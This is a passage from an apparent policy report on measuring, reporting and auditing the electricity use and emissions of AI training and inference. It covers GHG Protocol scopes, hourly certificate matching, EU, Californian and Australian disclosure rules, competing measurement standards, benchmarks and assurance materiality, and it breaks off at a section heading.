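The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits itself, for example by burning gas in a turbine beside its data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys and uses. Scope 3 covers everything else along its supply chain, from the manufacture of its chips to the use of its products.

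The scope of a training run's electricity depends on who runs the building:

| How the developer gets its computing | Developer's account | Data centre owner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the data centre and buys electricity | Scope 2 | Same company |
| Owns the data centre and burns gas for power | Scope 1 | Same company |
| Rents servers from a cloud company | Scope 3 | Scope 2 |
| Puts its own servers in a rented hall | Scope 2 or 3, depending on what it counts as its own operations | Scope 3 or 2 |

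A developer that moves its training from its own data centre to a cloud company's cuts its Scope 2 emissions without saving any electricity. Its Scope 3 emissions rise instead, if it reports them. The same emissions also count towards the cloud company's Scope 2, and a share of them may count again in the Scope 3 of a bank that uses the finished model. The GHG Protocol allows this overlap by design, so that each company sees the emissions it can influence, but it means that nobody can calculate the AI industry's total by adding up company reports.

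The developer needs figures from the cloud company to report its Scope 3 emissions. The AI Act's form lets providers enter "N/A" when they lack such figures. For Scope 3, the developer can normally use an estimate instead, but it may not learn how good that estimate is.

### One site, several carbon figures

The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance requires companies to calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the location-based method as using the average emissions of the grid where the company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company buys, so electricity covered by a certificate or contract from a wind or solar farm is counted at that farm's emissions, which are usually zero.

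Suppose a data centre uses 10,000 MWh a year on a grid that emits 0.35 kg per kWh. Its owner buys certificates from wind and solar farms for the full 10,000 MWh, but only 60% of the site's consumption falls in hours when those farms produce enough to cover it.

| Method | Electricity with emissions | Factor (kg per kWh) | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 10,000 MWh | 0.35 | 3,500 tonnes |
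| Market-based, matched over the year | 0 MWh | | 0 tonnes |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 4,000 MWh | 0.35 | 1,400 tonnes |

A 2% error in the facility meter would shift the location-based figure of 3,500 tonnes by 70 tonnes. Even an operator who logged only the GPUs, and so missed 44% of the servers' energy as in Luo and colleagues' tests, would be wrong by about 1,540 tonnes. Switching to the annual market-based method removes all 3,500 tonnes if the owner buys enough certificates. Metering errors then no longer affect the reported figure, because every kWh is multiplied by zero.

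The figure of 1,400 tonnes assumes that electricity in the unmatched hours has the grid's average emissions. It may well be dirtier, since a shortfall in wind and solar output at night affects other users as well as the site. If the grid emits 0.25 kg per kWh in the matched hours and 0.50 in the others, the site's average is still 0.35, but emissions from the unmatched hours rise to 2,000 tonnes.

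Certificates can't reduce Scope 1 emissions. A developer that generates its own electricity from gas has to report what the turbines emit, however many certificates it buys.

### The GHG Protocol's proposal for hourly matching

Under the current Scope 2 guidance, a certificate should come from the same market as the electricity consumption and match its timing as closely as possible. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* explains that companies have taken this to mean the same year and a market as large as the EU, or the United States and Canada together. A data centre in Virginia can therefore claim the output of a wind farm in Alberta from six months earlier.

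The GHG Protocol proposed two changes in October 2025. Large companies would have to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and the certificates would have to come from a region whose power plants could plausibly deliver electricity to the site, a requirement called deliverability. Companies below a size threshold could keep matching annually, and a legacy clause would protect some existing contracts.

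The proposal would also change the emission factor for electricity that no certificate covers. Companies would use the residual mix, which is the average emissions of electricity that nobody has claimed. Where no residual mix is available, they would use a fossil-fuel factor instead of the grid average. For the invented site's 4,000 unmatched MWh, a gas factor of 0.40 kg per kWh gives 1,600 tonnes, and a coal factor of 0.90 gives 3,600. With coal, the market-based figure is higher than the location-based one, even though the company bought certificates for every MWh. An auditor would have to check this default factor as carefully as the certificates.

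A company without hourly meter data could use a standard load profile. The simplest spreads the year's total evenly, which for this site means about 1.14 MWh in each of the 8,760 hours. That is probably close enough for a training cluster that runs day and night. For a chatbot site that is busiest after sunset and buys solar certificates, a flat profile would count some of the evening's consumption as daytime use and so overstate how much of the site's consumption the certificates cover.

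#### Arguments for and against

Under annual matching, solar certificates can cover electricity that a site used at night, a weakness also found in the EU's data centre label. Hourly matching is meant to prevent this. The GHG Protocol also expects hourly rules to make certificates more valuable at times and places where clean power is scarce, which would reward batteries and plants that can run at night. It cites several studies in which annual matching let companies meet their targets without meaningfully reducing emissions in regions where renewables were already cheap.

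Many companies oppose making the hourly and deliverability rules mandatory. Insurance Journal (2026) counted more than 60 signatories, including Apple and Amazon, to a joint statement in April 2026. ESG Today reported that the signatories want the rules to be optional because they think mandatory rules would discourage the long-term contracts that help finance new wind and solar farms. Other respondents pointed to the cost of data systems and audits.

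In its summary of the research, the GHG Protocol concedes that annual matching can be effective and cheaper in some contexts, and that contracts with distant solar farms have helped to build new capacity. But it wants companies to report those benefits in a separate statement rather than deduct them from the emissions of the electricity they used.

The non-profit WattTime (2026) opposes the proposal on different grounds, arguing in a formal complaint that hourly matching has no scientific basis as a way to drive real decarbonisation and that the GHG Protocol has misapplied the academic research. Its co-founder Gavin McCormick would prefer options that are "cheap but more impactful". For example, a solar farm on a distant, coal-heavy grid might prevent more emissions than one near the data centre, but it would earn no credit under the deliverability rule.

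Much of the disagreement is about what the market-based figure is meant to describe. Zero is correct for the invented site if the figure describes what the company bought, in which case hourly matching adds little, but it is wrong if the figure describes the electricity the site used. A comment letter on IAS Plus objects that hourly matching may discourage investment in renewables, and also that a measurement method shouldn't be designed to influence investment. If the second point is right, the first is not a reason to reject a more accurate measurement.

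The hourly figure seems to be much better evidence than the annual one for an AI company's claim that its models "run on" clean power. Neither figure shows that the company's purchases lowered emissions.

#### Where the revision stands

The consultation ended in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Non-profits and academics were split. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the result reflects the views of those who have to comply more than the merits of the proposal. Deliverability was more popular, with more supporters than opponents among non-profits, academics, governments and consultants.

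In July the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for more work on several market-based approaches instead of one. The GHG Protocol has also agreed to merge its company standards with ISO 14064-1, the international standard on the same subject (GHG Protocol, 2026). The combined draft is now due for public consultation in the second quarter of 2027, and the final standard is due in the fourth quarter of 2028. Annual matching therefore remains acceptable for at least two more years. KPMG points out that even then legal requirements won't change automatically, because the European Commission and the body that issues IFRS S2 would each have to decide whether to adopt the new standard.

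Disclosure may come sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the SBTi's new rules require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. The invented company could keep its claim of 100% renewable electricity, but it would have to publish the 60% as well. That looks like a sensible compromise, since readers could choose the figure that answers their question.

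Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour using granular certificates, which record the hour of generation as well as the amount (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*). These certificates give an auditor better evidence than annual ones, but someone still has to compare them with the site's hourly meter readings.

### What companies must report and have checked

Three sets of rules cover many of the companies that train or host AI models. IFRS S2 takes effect only in countries that adopt it, so the last column uses Australia as an example.

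| | EU: CSRD | California: SB 253 | Australia: IFRS S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies with turnover above €450 million and more than 1,000 employees | US companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in California | The largest companies first, smaller ones in stages |
| Start | Financial year 2027 for the second wave, first reports in 2028 | Scopes 1 and 2 in 2026, Scope 3 in 2027 | Financial years from 1 January 2025 |
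| Assurance | Limited | Limited, then reasonable from 2030 for Scopes 1 and 2 | Limited at first, reasonable for years from 1 July 2030 |
| Scope 2 method | Both | Both | Location-based, with information on contracts |

#### The EU after the Omnibus cuts

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires large companies to publish a sustainability report and have it independently checked. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, cut back the CSRD in February 2026 and replaced its threshold of 250 employees. Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) estimates that the new threshold exempts roughly 80% of the companies previously covered.

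Because a company has to exceed both limits, an AI developer with a turnover of €2 billion and 900 employees would be exempt, even if it used more electricity than a manufacturer with ten times the staff. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover in the EU exceeds €450 million, and so are their EU subsidiaries and branches with a turnover above €200 million, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The directive allows an exemption for 2025 and 2026 for companies that had to start reporting for 2024 but fall below the new limits. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the changes into national law.

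The detailed contents are in the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. The Commission adopted a revised, shorter set in July 2026 (EUbusiness, *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses*, 2026), which has since become law. The climate standard covers energy consumption as well as emissions, so a reader can get a figure in MWh without calculating it from tonnes of emissions.

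Omnibus I also limits what a reporting company can demand from its suppliers. A supplier with no more than 1,000 employees may refuse to give information beyond what a voluntary standard for smaller companies covers. For example, a small developer can refuse to tell a bank how much energy its model uses per million tokens if the voluntary standard doesn't include that figure. The bank may then use an estimate, and its auditor has to respect the developer's right to refuse. Companies may also leave trade secrets out of their reports. A company-wide electricity total is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, but a breakdown by model might.

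The EU has settled for limited assurance, the weaker level. The original law had the Commission consider standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028, but Omnibus I removed that step to avoid higher costs. The Commission still has to adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 July 2027, nine months later than first planned. Sustainability Online's *Consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards opens* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on the drafts on 12 November. If the Commission meets the deadline, assurers will check the second wave's first reports under a common EU standard. Limited assurance can involve very different amounts of work, so a common standard may do more to make these figures reliable than the name "limited assurance" suggests.

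#### California's SB 253

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, SB 253, requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol and publish their emissions. This gives the public far more information than the state's new data centre law does. The California Air Resources Board, which administers SB 253, set 10 August 2026 as the first reporting deadline. The statute requires limited assurance from the first year. However, the 2026 figures are a weak test of what the law can do, because the Board said it wouldn't require assurance for that year's reports and let companies base them on data they were already collecting.

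A developer that rents all its servers has almost no Scope 2 emissions from AI, so its first report could leave out nearly all the emissions from training. Those emissions should appear when Scope 3 reporting begins in 2027. However, limited assurance for Scope 3 wouldn't start before 2030, and until 2030 companies face Scope 3 penalties only if they fail to file. The cloud company's Scope 2 figure would cover the same electricity earlier and with a stronger check, but would combine it with the electricity used for all its other customers.

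Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, arguing among other things that SB 253 compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In November 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, a companion law on climate-risk reports, while it considered their appeal, but declined to suspend SB 253. The court did not decide in that order whether either law is constitutional.

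#### IFRS S2

IFRS S2 is a climate reporting standard from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), the sister body of the board that writes the accounting rules used in most of the world. It requires companies to report emissions in all three scopes. For Scope 2, the only figure it requires is the location-based one, but companies must also disclose any information about their contracts that readers need to understand that figure. The invented company would have to report 3,500 tonnes and couldn't report zero instead.

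IFRS S2 does not require assurance, so each country decides whether to require it. A company can therefore comply with the standard without having its emissions checked. Australia begins with limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions and moves to reasonable assurance on the whole climate report.

IFRS S2 refers to the GHG Protocol's 2004 standard, which the planned merger with ISO would replace. An advisory committee to the FRC, the UK's accounting regulator, wants the ISSB to work with the GHG Protocol so that their rules at least don't contradict each other.

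### What the assurer vouches for

Company accounts give an auditor several things that AI-specific rules don't. The company has to say which businesses and buildings its figures include, the reporting criteria are public, and an outsider checks the result. The auditor can also compare reported electricity use with the company's bills, which model documentation doesn't include. If the invented site's power costs €80 per MWh, its 10,000 MWh should match about €800,000 of invoices in the financial accounts. A company that left out a whole data centre would have to explain why its invoices didn't match its reported use.

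In its environmental report for 2024, Google reported 30.8 million MWh of electricity for its data centres. Ernst & Young gave limited assurance on selected emissions, energy and water figures for the company, meaning that it found nothing to suggest those figures were materially wrong under Google's stated criteria. It gave no opinion on the rest of the report, such as the descriptions of Google's plans or the benefits of its products. The report has no figure for the electricity used by AI, so Ernst & Young could not vouch for one. The data centres also run Search, YouTube, Gmail and the computing of Google's cloud customers.

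Google's company total is also so large that one training run could be measured badly or left out without making the total materially wrong. If an assurer treated 5% as material, a common threshold for emissions, the tolerance on 30.8 million MWh would be 1.54 million MWh. That is about 90 times the 16,900 MWh used by the training run in the worked example. An assured company total therefore offers little support for the figure a provider enters on the AI Act's form.

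AI's share is even harder to identify in Amazon's accounts, because they also include warehouses and deliveries. In July, Holder (2026) reported in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* that the company had achieved this match while its emissions rose. This is possible because clean-power purchases lower market-based Scope 2 emissions, but not Scope 1 emissions from the fuel that vans burn or Scope 3 emissions from the concrete, steel and chips for new data centres.

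Comparing one year with the next doesn't isolate AI either. If a cloud company's electricity use rises from 10 to 12 TWh, the extra 2 TWh could come from AI, from more video storage, or from customers who closed their own server rooms. AI's use could also have grown by more than 2 TWh if the company made its other services more efficient. To determine AI's share, the assurer would need the company to report AI electricity separately and to state how it divides the energy of shared servers.

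## Comparable figures: competing standards and the missing EU method

Even if an auditor confirmed Google's figure per Gemini prompt and Mistral's per answer, a buyer couldn't tell which model uses less electricity. The EU AI Act provides for a common method, but the EU hasn't adopted one. Standards bodies, companies and universities have meanwhile written several of their own.

Few figures are available to compare so far. Arcep (2025), France's telecoms regulator, cites an analysis of 754 models from 2010 to early 2025. Developers published nothing about environmental impact for 84% of the models, and only indirect information, such as the model's size, for another 14%. They published direct figures, such as measured energy, for 2%, or about 15 models.

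### Two provisions and no method yet

Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules, on how to measure and calculate the figures in a provider's technical documentation, particularly those on compute and energy. The aim is to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". The Commission doesn't have to use this power, and so far it hasn't.

Under Article 40(2), the Commission must ask the European standards bodies for standards on AI's use of resources. According to the SDIA, an association for sustainable digital infrastructure, the request must cover a high-risk system's energy use "during its lifecycle", but only the "energy-efficient development" of general-purpose models. Read literally, a standard for general-purpose models could cover energy use only up to the end of training and leave out the electricity used to answer users' questions.

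The standards bodies haven't delivered these standards, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. The SDIA notes that the Commission sent a first request in May 2023, many months before the Act's text was final. AI standards in general have also drawn complaints about secrecy, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission on 27 November to make their development more open.

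A company that follows an officially recognised EU standard can presume that it complies with the law, but it may comply in another way. A delegated act, by contrast, applies to every provider. Commission officials planned to use one after the other. They had asked the standards groups to look for a method, and Kilian Gross, a head of unit, told an event in November 2024 that "once we have the methodology, we can put this in a delegated act" (Euronews).

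That order makes sense, because the engineers who know how to meter a server work in the standards groups. But a delay in the standards also delays the binding rule, and two years later neither exists. Article 53(5) does not require the Commission to wait. The next fixed date is 2 August 2028, when the Commission must report on the standards' progress. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) points out that this report could lead to binding measures if the standards fall short.

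### The Commission's study and the proposed label

The Commission has meanwhile commissioned a study on measuring AI's energy use, which could supply a method by another route. In April and May 2026 it consulted the people who would have to apply one. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* lists developers and deployers of all sizes among those invited, along with their suppliers of components and services. Jones (2026), in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*, describes the data the Commission asked about:

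| Layer | Examples | Use in an energy figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Operations and their precision, power draw, load factors | Estimating energy where nobody has metered it |
| Electricity | Readings from software or from hardware meters | Measuring energy directly |
| Hardware | Chip models, configuration, location, data centre overhead | Adding servers and cooling, choosing an emission factor |
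| Further information | Measurement methods, assumptions, energy supply | Repeating the calculation |

The energy estimates earlier in this report ignored precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations came to 16.9 GWh at 16 bits, but it would have used about 8.5 GWh if the developer had done all of it at 8 bits with the same utilisation and power draw. A method that starts from the number of operations therefore needs the precision as well, or its result can be wrong by a factor of two.

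The list covers most of what an auditor would want, so the Commission seems to know what to ask for. It is less clear whether providers can get this information, which the consultation also asked about, for both training and inference. The suppliers' answers could be the most useful, because if cloud companies told the Commission that they could easily share power readings and PUE, the Code of Practice's "N/A" exemption would be hard to defend.

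The AI Office plans to publish a summary of the responses, but none seems to have appeared yet. According to Digital Watch, the summary will contain only aggregated data and no direct quotations. Anonymity may well have produced franker answers, but readers won't know whether "this information is unavailable" came from a start-up that can't get the information or a cloud company that doesn't want to disclose it.

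The study is also meant to support the design of an energy label for AI models, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission is exploring a label for energy efficiency and carbon footprint but lacks a legal basis for one in the AI Act.

The doubt seems justified. Article 53(5) concerns methods for the technical documentation, which authorities have to keep confidential. It would let the Commission specify how a provider calculates its model's energy use, but probably not require the provider to show customers the result. The data centre label doesn't have this problem because it is based on the Energy Efficiency Directive.

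The Commission could propose a new law, which would probably take years, or it could make the label voluntary. Article 95 of the Act already encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, with clear objectives and indicators. But developers of efficient models have the most reason to join, so the missing models would tend to be the ones buyers most need to know about.

Public buyers could put some pressure on the rest. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue for standardised AI labels that include energy use. Their model is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which became a practical necessity in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules. If European ministries bought only labelled models, most large providers would want a label, but someone would still have to decide how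 to calculate its energy figure.

### What the published methods settle

In May 2026, the G7 French Presidency compiled an overview of voluntary initiatives, as called for in the G7's work plan on energy and AI. Its 13 entries include company reports and free calculators as well as formal standards. The Presidency did not choose among them or identify which ones conflict. Their results are expressed in kilowatt-hours, joules, grams of CO2 per unit of work and the impact categories of life-cycle analysis, so the overview does not give providers a single international method to follow.

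Five of the entries are the main candidates for a common method:

| Method | Status | Main result | Largest gap for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | The G7 overview classes it as a standard | Life-cycle impacts, from raw materials onwards | No energy figure among its headline indicators |
| IEEE P7100 | Project number, so not yet an approved standard | kWh, litres, emissions, waste, operations per kWh | Not final |
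| SCI for AI | Published by the Green Software Foundation, still evolving | Grams of CO2 equivalent per unit of work | Score depends on the grid |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 | French "pre-standard" | Life-cycle impacts | No energy figure among its headline indicators |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Technical report | An overview of possible metrics | Contains no requirements to comply with |

ISO/IEC TR 20226 is the easiest to rule out because a company can't comply with a technical report, which only collects information for people who write standards. The G7 overview describes the document as covering AI's carbon impact, waste and use of resources, but lists indicators such as error rates, bias and response time, none of which measures energy. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a similar report, TR 18145, with guidance on environmentally sustainable AI.

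The G7 overview treats ITU-T L.1801, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, and ES 204 135, from the European standards body ETSI, as a single entry. Both standards cover training and inference and count energy and raw materials over the whole life cycle, so a company that left out chip manufacture or inference couldn't claim to have followed them. A life-cycle analysis can still leave out the energy figure, as Mistral's did under AFNOR's method.

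P7100, from the engineering association IEEE, fits the AI Act better. It makes energy in kWh a separate result and also covers shared machines. IEEE hasn't yet approved it as a standard, which is why its number starts with "P" for "project". A provider could use parts of it now, but the final version may differ.

The ITU's broader report, *Measuring what matters* (2026), blames the poor state of the data on the lack of standard units and an "overreliance on proxies", and calls for harmonised international standards. However, the first tool it recommends is a calculator that uses the chip's rated power, which is also a proxy.

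### The SCI formula

SCI stands for Software Carbon Intensity. The formula gives a rate of emissions:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is the energy in kWh, I is the carbon intensity of the local grid, and R is the functional unit, such as a token or an image. M is the total emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, multiplied by the fraction of its lifespan that the work took and by the fraction of its resources that the work reserved.

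Some of the formula's details are better than anything in the AI Act. E covers all the hardware that the operator reserves, including idle machines. The formula excludes carbon offsets. The Green Software Foundation also sets a unit for each kind of AI, for example one token for a language model, one second for a video generator and one completed workflow for an agent.

But the score measures emissions, so it can rank models in a different order than electricity use would. In a hypothetical example, a server running Model A uses 7 kWh in one hour and produces 10 million tokens. Manufacturing the server caused 3,000 kg of emissions, which comes to 86 g per hour over its four-year life. Model B needs two of these servers to do the same work. For grid emissions, the example uses the foundation's rough figures of 350 g per kWh for Germany and 20 g for Sweden.

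| | Energy | Emissions from electricity | Hardware | Score per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A in Germany | 7 kWh | 2,450 g | 86 g | 254 g |
| Model A in Sweden | 7 kWh | 140 g | 86 g | 23 g |
| Model B in Sweden | 14 kWh | 280 g | 171 g | 45 g |

Model B uses twice as much electricity as Model A, but its score in Sweden is less than a fifth of Model A's in Germany. The scores rank the models correctly by emissions, but a rule about energy needs the opposite ranking. The foundation concedes that kWh are simpler to verify and easier to compare across borders, and that saving energy is worthwhile on any grid. It recommends that providers report energy use (E) alongside emissions, which would solve the problem for those that did.

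For training, SCI for AI lets the provider pick one of three units, and the choice can determine which model scores better. For example, two hypothetical models each needed 6 × 10^24 operations and 4,200 MWh on the same grid. Model C has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, while Model D has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion. Both used the same amount of electricity per operation, but Model C used half as much as Model D per parameter and twice as much per token.

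| Energy per | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 700 MWh | 700 MWh |
| Trillion training tokens | 420 MWh | 210 MWh |
| Billion parameters | 42 MWh | 84 MWh |

Each developer can truthfully advertise its model as twice as efficient as the other's. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the unit, or by asking for the total in MWh and letting readers do the division.

The Green Software Foundation calls the method "ISO-standardized", which is only partly right. The ISO standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, covers software in general and predates the extension to AI. The foundation warns that the extension's units and boundaries may change.

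### Benchmarks: the same task on the same machine

In a benchmark, one tester runs many models through the same tasks on stated hardware and measures the energy they use. This produces comparable figures without asking each company to account for its own service.

AI Energy Score, a project of Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, does this for inference and publishes a leaderboard and a label. It keeps the tasks and hardware fixed so that differences come from the models. The ML.ENERGY Initiative at the University of Michigan has its own benchmark and leaderboard, and measures energy with a tool called Zeus. The G7 French Presidency describes ML.ENERGY's tests as running under "realistic service conditions", meaning that a server handles many requests together, as it would for paying customers.

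That difference matters a great deal. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can use a single reading for every request in the batch. In a simplified form:

energy per request = shared energy ÷ batch size + the request's own energy

For two invented models that each write a 500-token answer on the same chip:

| | Shared energy | Own energy | Batch of 1 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 64 |
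|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.6 Wh | 0.10 Wh | 1.70 Wh | 0.30 Wh | 0.13 Wh |
| Model Y | 3.2 Wh | 0.04 Wh | 3.24 Wh | 0.44 Wh | 0.09 Wh |

Model X uses almost 14 times as much energy per request at the smallest batch size as at the largest. Model Y uses nearly twice as much as Model X when requests run one at a time, but about 30% less when 64 run together. The ranking therefore depends on batch size, and a leaderboard that tested only one size would show only one of the two rankings.

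Output length and hardware also affect the figures. If Model X wrote 5,000 tokens instead of 500, it would use at least ten times as much energy, and probably more, because long requests take up more memory and so fewer fit in a batch. A chip that does twice as much work per joule would halve every number in the table.

A benchmark therefore has to publish the batch size, chip and answer lengths with each result, and preferably results for several settings. It also has to name its measuring tool. AI Energy Score uses CodeCarbon, whose readings were too low in Fischer's tests. If CodeCarbon misses about the same share of the energy used by every model, the ranking is unaffected, but the scores should not be multiplied by a number of requests to estimate an electricity bill.

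The larger gap is closed models, which include many of the most widely used ones. A leaderboard has to leave them out unless their developers run the test themselves and hand over the logs. Benchmarks of finished models also don't measure the energy used to train them.

### Should one method be mandatory?

The argument for a single compulsory method is that it would make providers' figures comparable. Without one, a company can pick the boundary, batch size and unit that suit it, and each choice can change the reported figure more than a year of engineering would. Wasi and colleagues would require every provider to report inference energy under a standard test that specifies the task, the hardware and the measurement protocol. A single method would also save companies work. The Green Software Foundation admits that a provider that adopts SCI for AI now may have to report again when the EU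 standards arrive.

Critics can object that a fixed test doesn't reflect real use, since real customers send longer prompts, attach files and run agents for hours. Companies will also tune their models for the test, for example by training them to give short answers to similar questions. The choice of hardware may be unfair, since a test on an NVIDIA chip is a poor guide to the energy use of a Gemini model that Google designed to run on its own TPUs. And a test can go out of date within a year or two. A method from the days of short chats would probably have ignored cache reads, which matter a lot for coding agents.

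Carmakers have faced a compulsory test for decades, and their record supports both sides. Until 2017 the EU tested new cars on the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed laboratory sequence of mostly gentle accelerations and steady speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official values with drivers' actual fuel use. The gap grew from under 10% for cars from 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s, largely because carmakers had learned to prepare their cars for the test. Volkswagen went further and installed software in its diesel engines that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test.

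The EU responded by replacing the driving cycle with a more demanding one, and since 2021 new cars have had to record their fuel use on the road. In the first data, which the Commission published in 2024, petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than in the test. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times as much as in the test, because their owners charged them far less than the test assumed.

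A 20% gap between test and road fuel use does little harm if it is the same for every car, since a buyer can still pick the most economical one. But the gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which makes comparisons misleading. Suppose a petrol car has a test value of 6.0 litres per 100 km and a plug-in hybrid 1.8, which is 70% less. With those average gaps, they would use 7.2 and 6.3 litres on the road, a difference of about 12%. An AI energy test could easily mislead in the same way about reasoning models and agents, because their energy use depends so heavily on what people ask them to do.

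The car industry's remedy would also work for AI. Regulators could require a fixed test for ranking models and also require providers to report their average energy use in service per million tokens of each kind. A provider that did well in the test but badly in service would be expected to explain the difference. This rule would make tuning for the test less attractive and give buyers a figure they could use in a budget. Testers could also keep some of the prompts secret and change them regularly.

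To keep standards from going out of date, Wasi and colleagues propose versioned protocols, which a standards body revises as the technology changes. The old European driving cycle became outdated because its last major revision was in the 1990s. Figures from different versions aren't directly comparable, so testers would need to run some models under both the old and the new version to link the two sets. Wasi and colleagues worry more about capture, in which large companies write a standard around their own tools and smaller ones can't afford to comply. They want open standards with free reference software, which would help, but somebody would still have to pay for the metered servers.

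Most of these objections concern inference. Training doesn't need a fixed test, because it happens once and nobody will repeat a run costing many millions to check the measurement. A common method for training would be a set of accounting rules, and the main decision is what to count. Wasi and colleagues would make reporting compulsory only for the final training run, with optional fields for experiments and earlier versions. A model that learned from a larger "teacher" model would have to link to the teacher's energy figure, so that its developer couldn't imply that it was trained from scratch with so little energy.

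That minimum seems too low, since work outside the main run can account for a large part of the total. But even a low minimum would give providers a common standard, which they don't have now. The EU's form already includes training energy in MWh. A delegated act could specify where to meter it, which runs to include, how to add cooling and how to state the uncertainty. The Commission could adopt those rules long before anyone agrees on a fair test for chatbots.

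## Verifiable figures: who can check them, and with what evidence

An audit needs public criteria, which a common method would provide. It also needs a definite claim, retained evidence, access for an independent auditor and an error small enough not to matter. The table shows whether the requirements in each set of rules meet these five conditions. A company can still arrange its own audit where the answer is "No".

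| Rules | Claim | Criteria | Evidence | Access | Error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | A provider can document a number without a boundary, a range or the readings behind it |
| EU data centre rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | The formulas are public, but nobody independent has to check the readings |
| US state laws | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | The utility's meter supports the site total, but several other figures are loosely defined |
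| Company emissions accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An assurer checks the company's total, which doesn't show any model's share |

Company accounts meet all five conditions only after an assurer has checked them. The AI Act is the only one of the four that requires reporting a model's energy use, but it does not fully meet any of the conditions.

### How large an error assurers accept

Emissions assurers often treat an error of 5% as material. Climate Leaders, a former programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave that figure as a rule of thumb. The Climate Registry's *General Verification Protocol* (2024) makes it binding on companies that publish verified emissions in the organisation's register. The 5% threshold applies separately to direct emissions and to each of the two Scope 2 figures. It is the same for limited assurance, the weaker check, as for reasonable assurance.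 The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3410, Assurance Engagements on Greenhouse Gas Statements* (2012), a national edition of the international standard, also keeps materiality the same for both levels.

ISSA 5000 will replace ISAE 3410 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025), so a company that reports by calendar year will first use it for its 2027 figures. The change helps with AI energy figures because the new standard applies to all assurance of sustainability information, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). ISAE 3410 doesn't cover product footprints or performance indicators, which are the closest things in it to a figure for one model. Australia already has a precedent for energy, because its auditing standards board (AUASB) counts statutory reports of energy consumption as greenhouse gas statements.

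ISSA 5000 sets no percentage for the materiality threshold and leaves it to the assurer's judgement. *A case study*, a guide from the accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ, applies a range of 1% to 5% to an invented consumer-goods company that reports 500,000 tonnes of direct emissions. The company's assurer picks 3%, or 15,000 tonnes, and sets a lower working limit of 11,250 tonnes, called performance materiality, in case several small undetected errors add up to a large one.

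For the 16,900 MWh training run in the earlier worked example, 5% is 845 MWh. At 3%, the threshold is 507 MWh and the working limit is about 380 MWh. If every sensor in the cluster had the same 5% bias, that bias alone would exceed the 3% threshold.

*Materiality Questions and Answers*, from New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, compares a steelmaker with a bank. Both have their direct emissions and those from purchased electricity assured, but readers tolerate less error from the steelmaker because these emissions are central to its business. By that reasoning, the error allowed for an AI developer should be closer to the steelmaker's, at least for electricity.

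An error threshold set as a percentage of the reported figure also fails when that figure is zero. Suppose a data centre reports no market-based emissions because it bought certificates for all its electricity, and the assurer finds that certificates for 100 MWh were invalid. At 0.35 kg per kWh, the error is 35 tonnes, or 1% of the site's location-based emissions of 3,500 tonnes. But it exceeds any percentage of zero, so the assurer has to choose another benchmark.

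Errors in opposite directions can cancel. In The Climate Registry's example, a 7% overstatement and a 5% understatement leave a net error of 2%, which passes. A provider could pass in the same way by counting server overhead twice and leaving out restarts. If it then corrected only the double counting for its next model, that model would look more efficient than it was.

### Can an estimate with 18% uncertainty pass?

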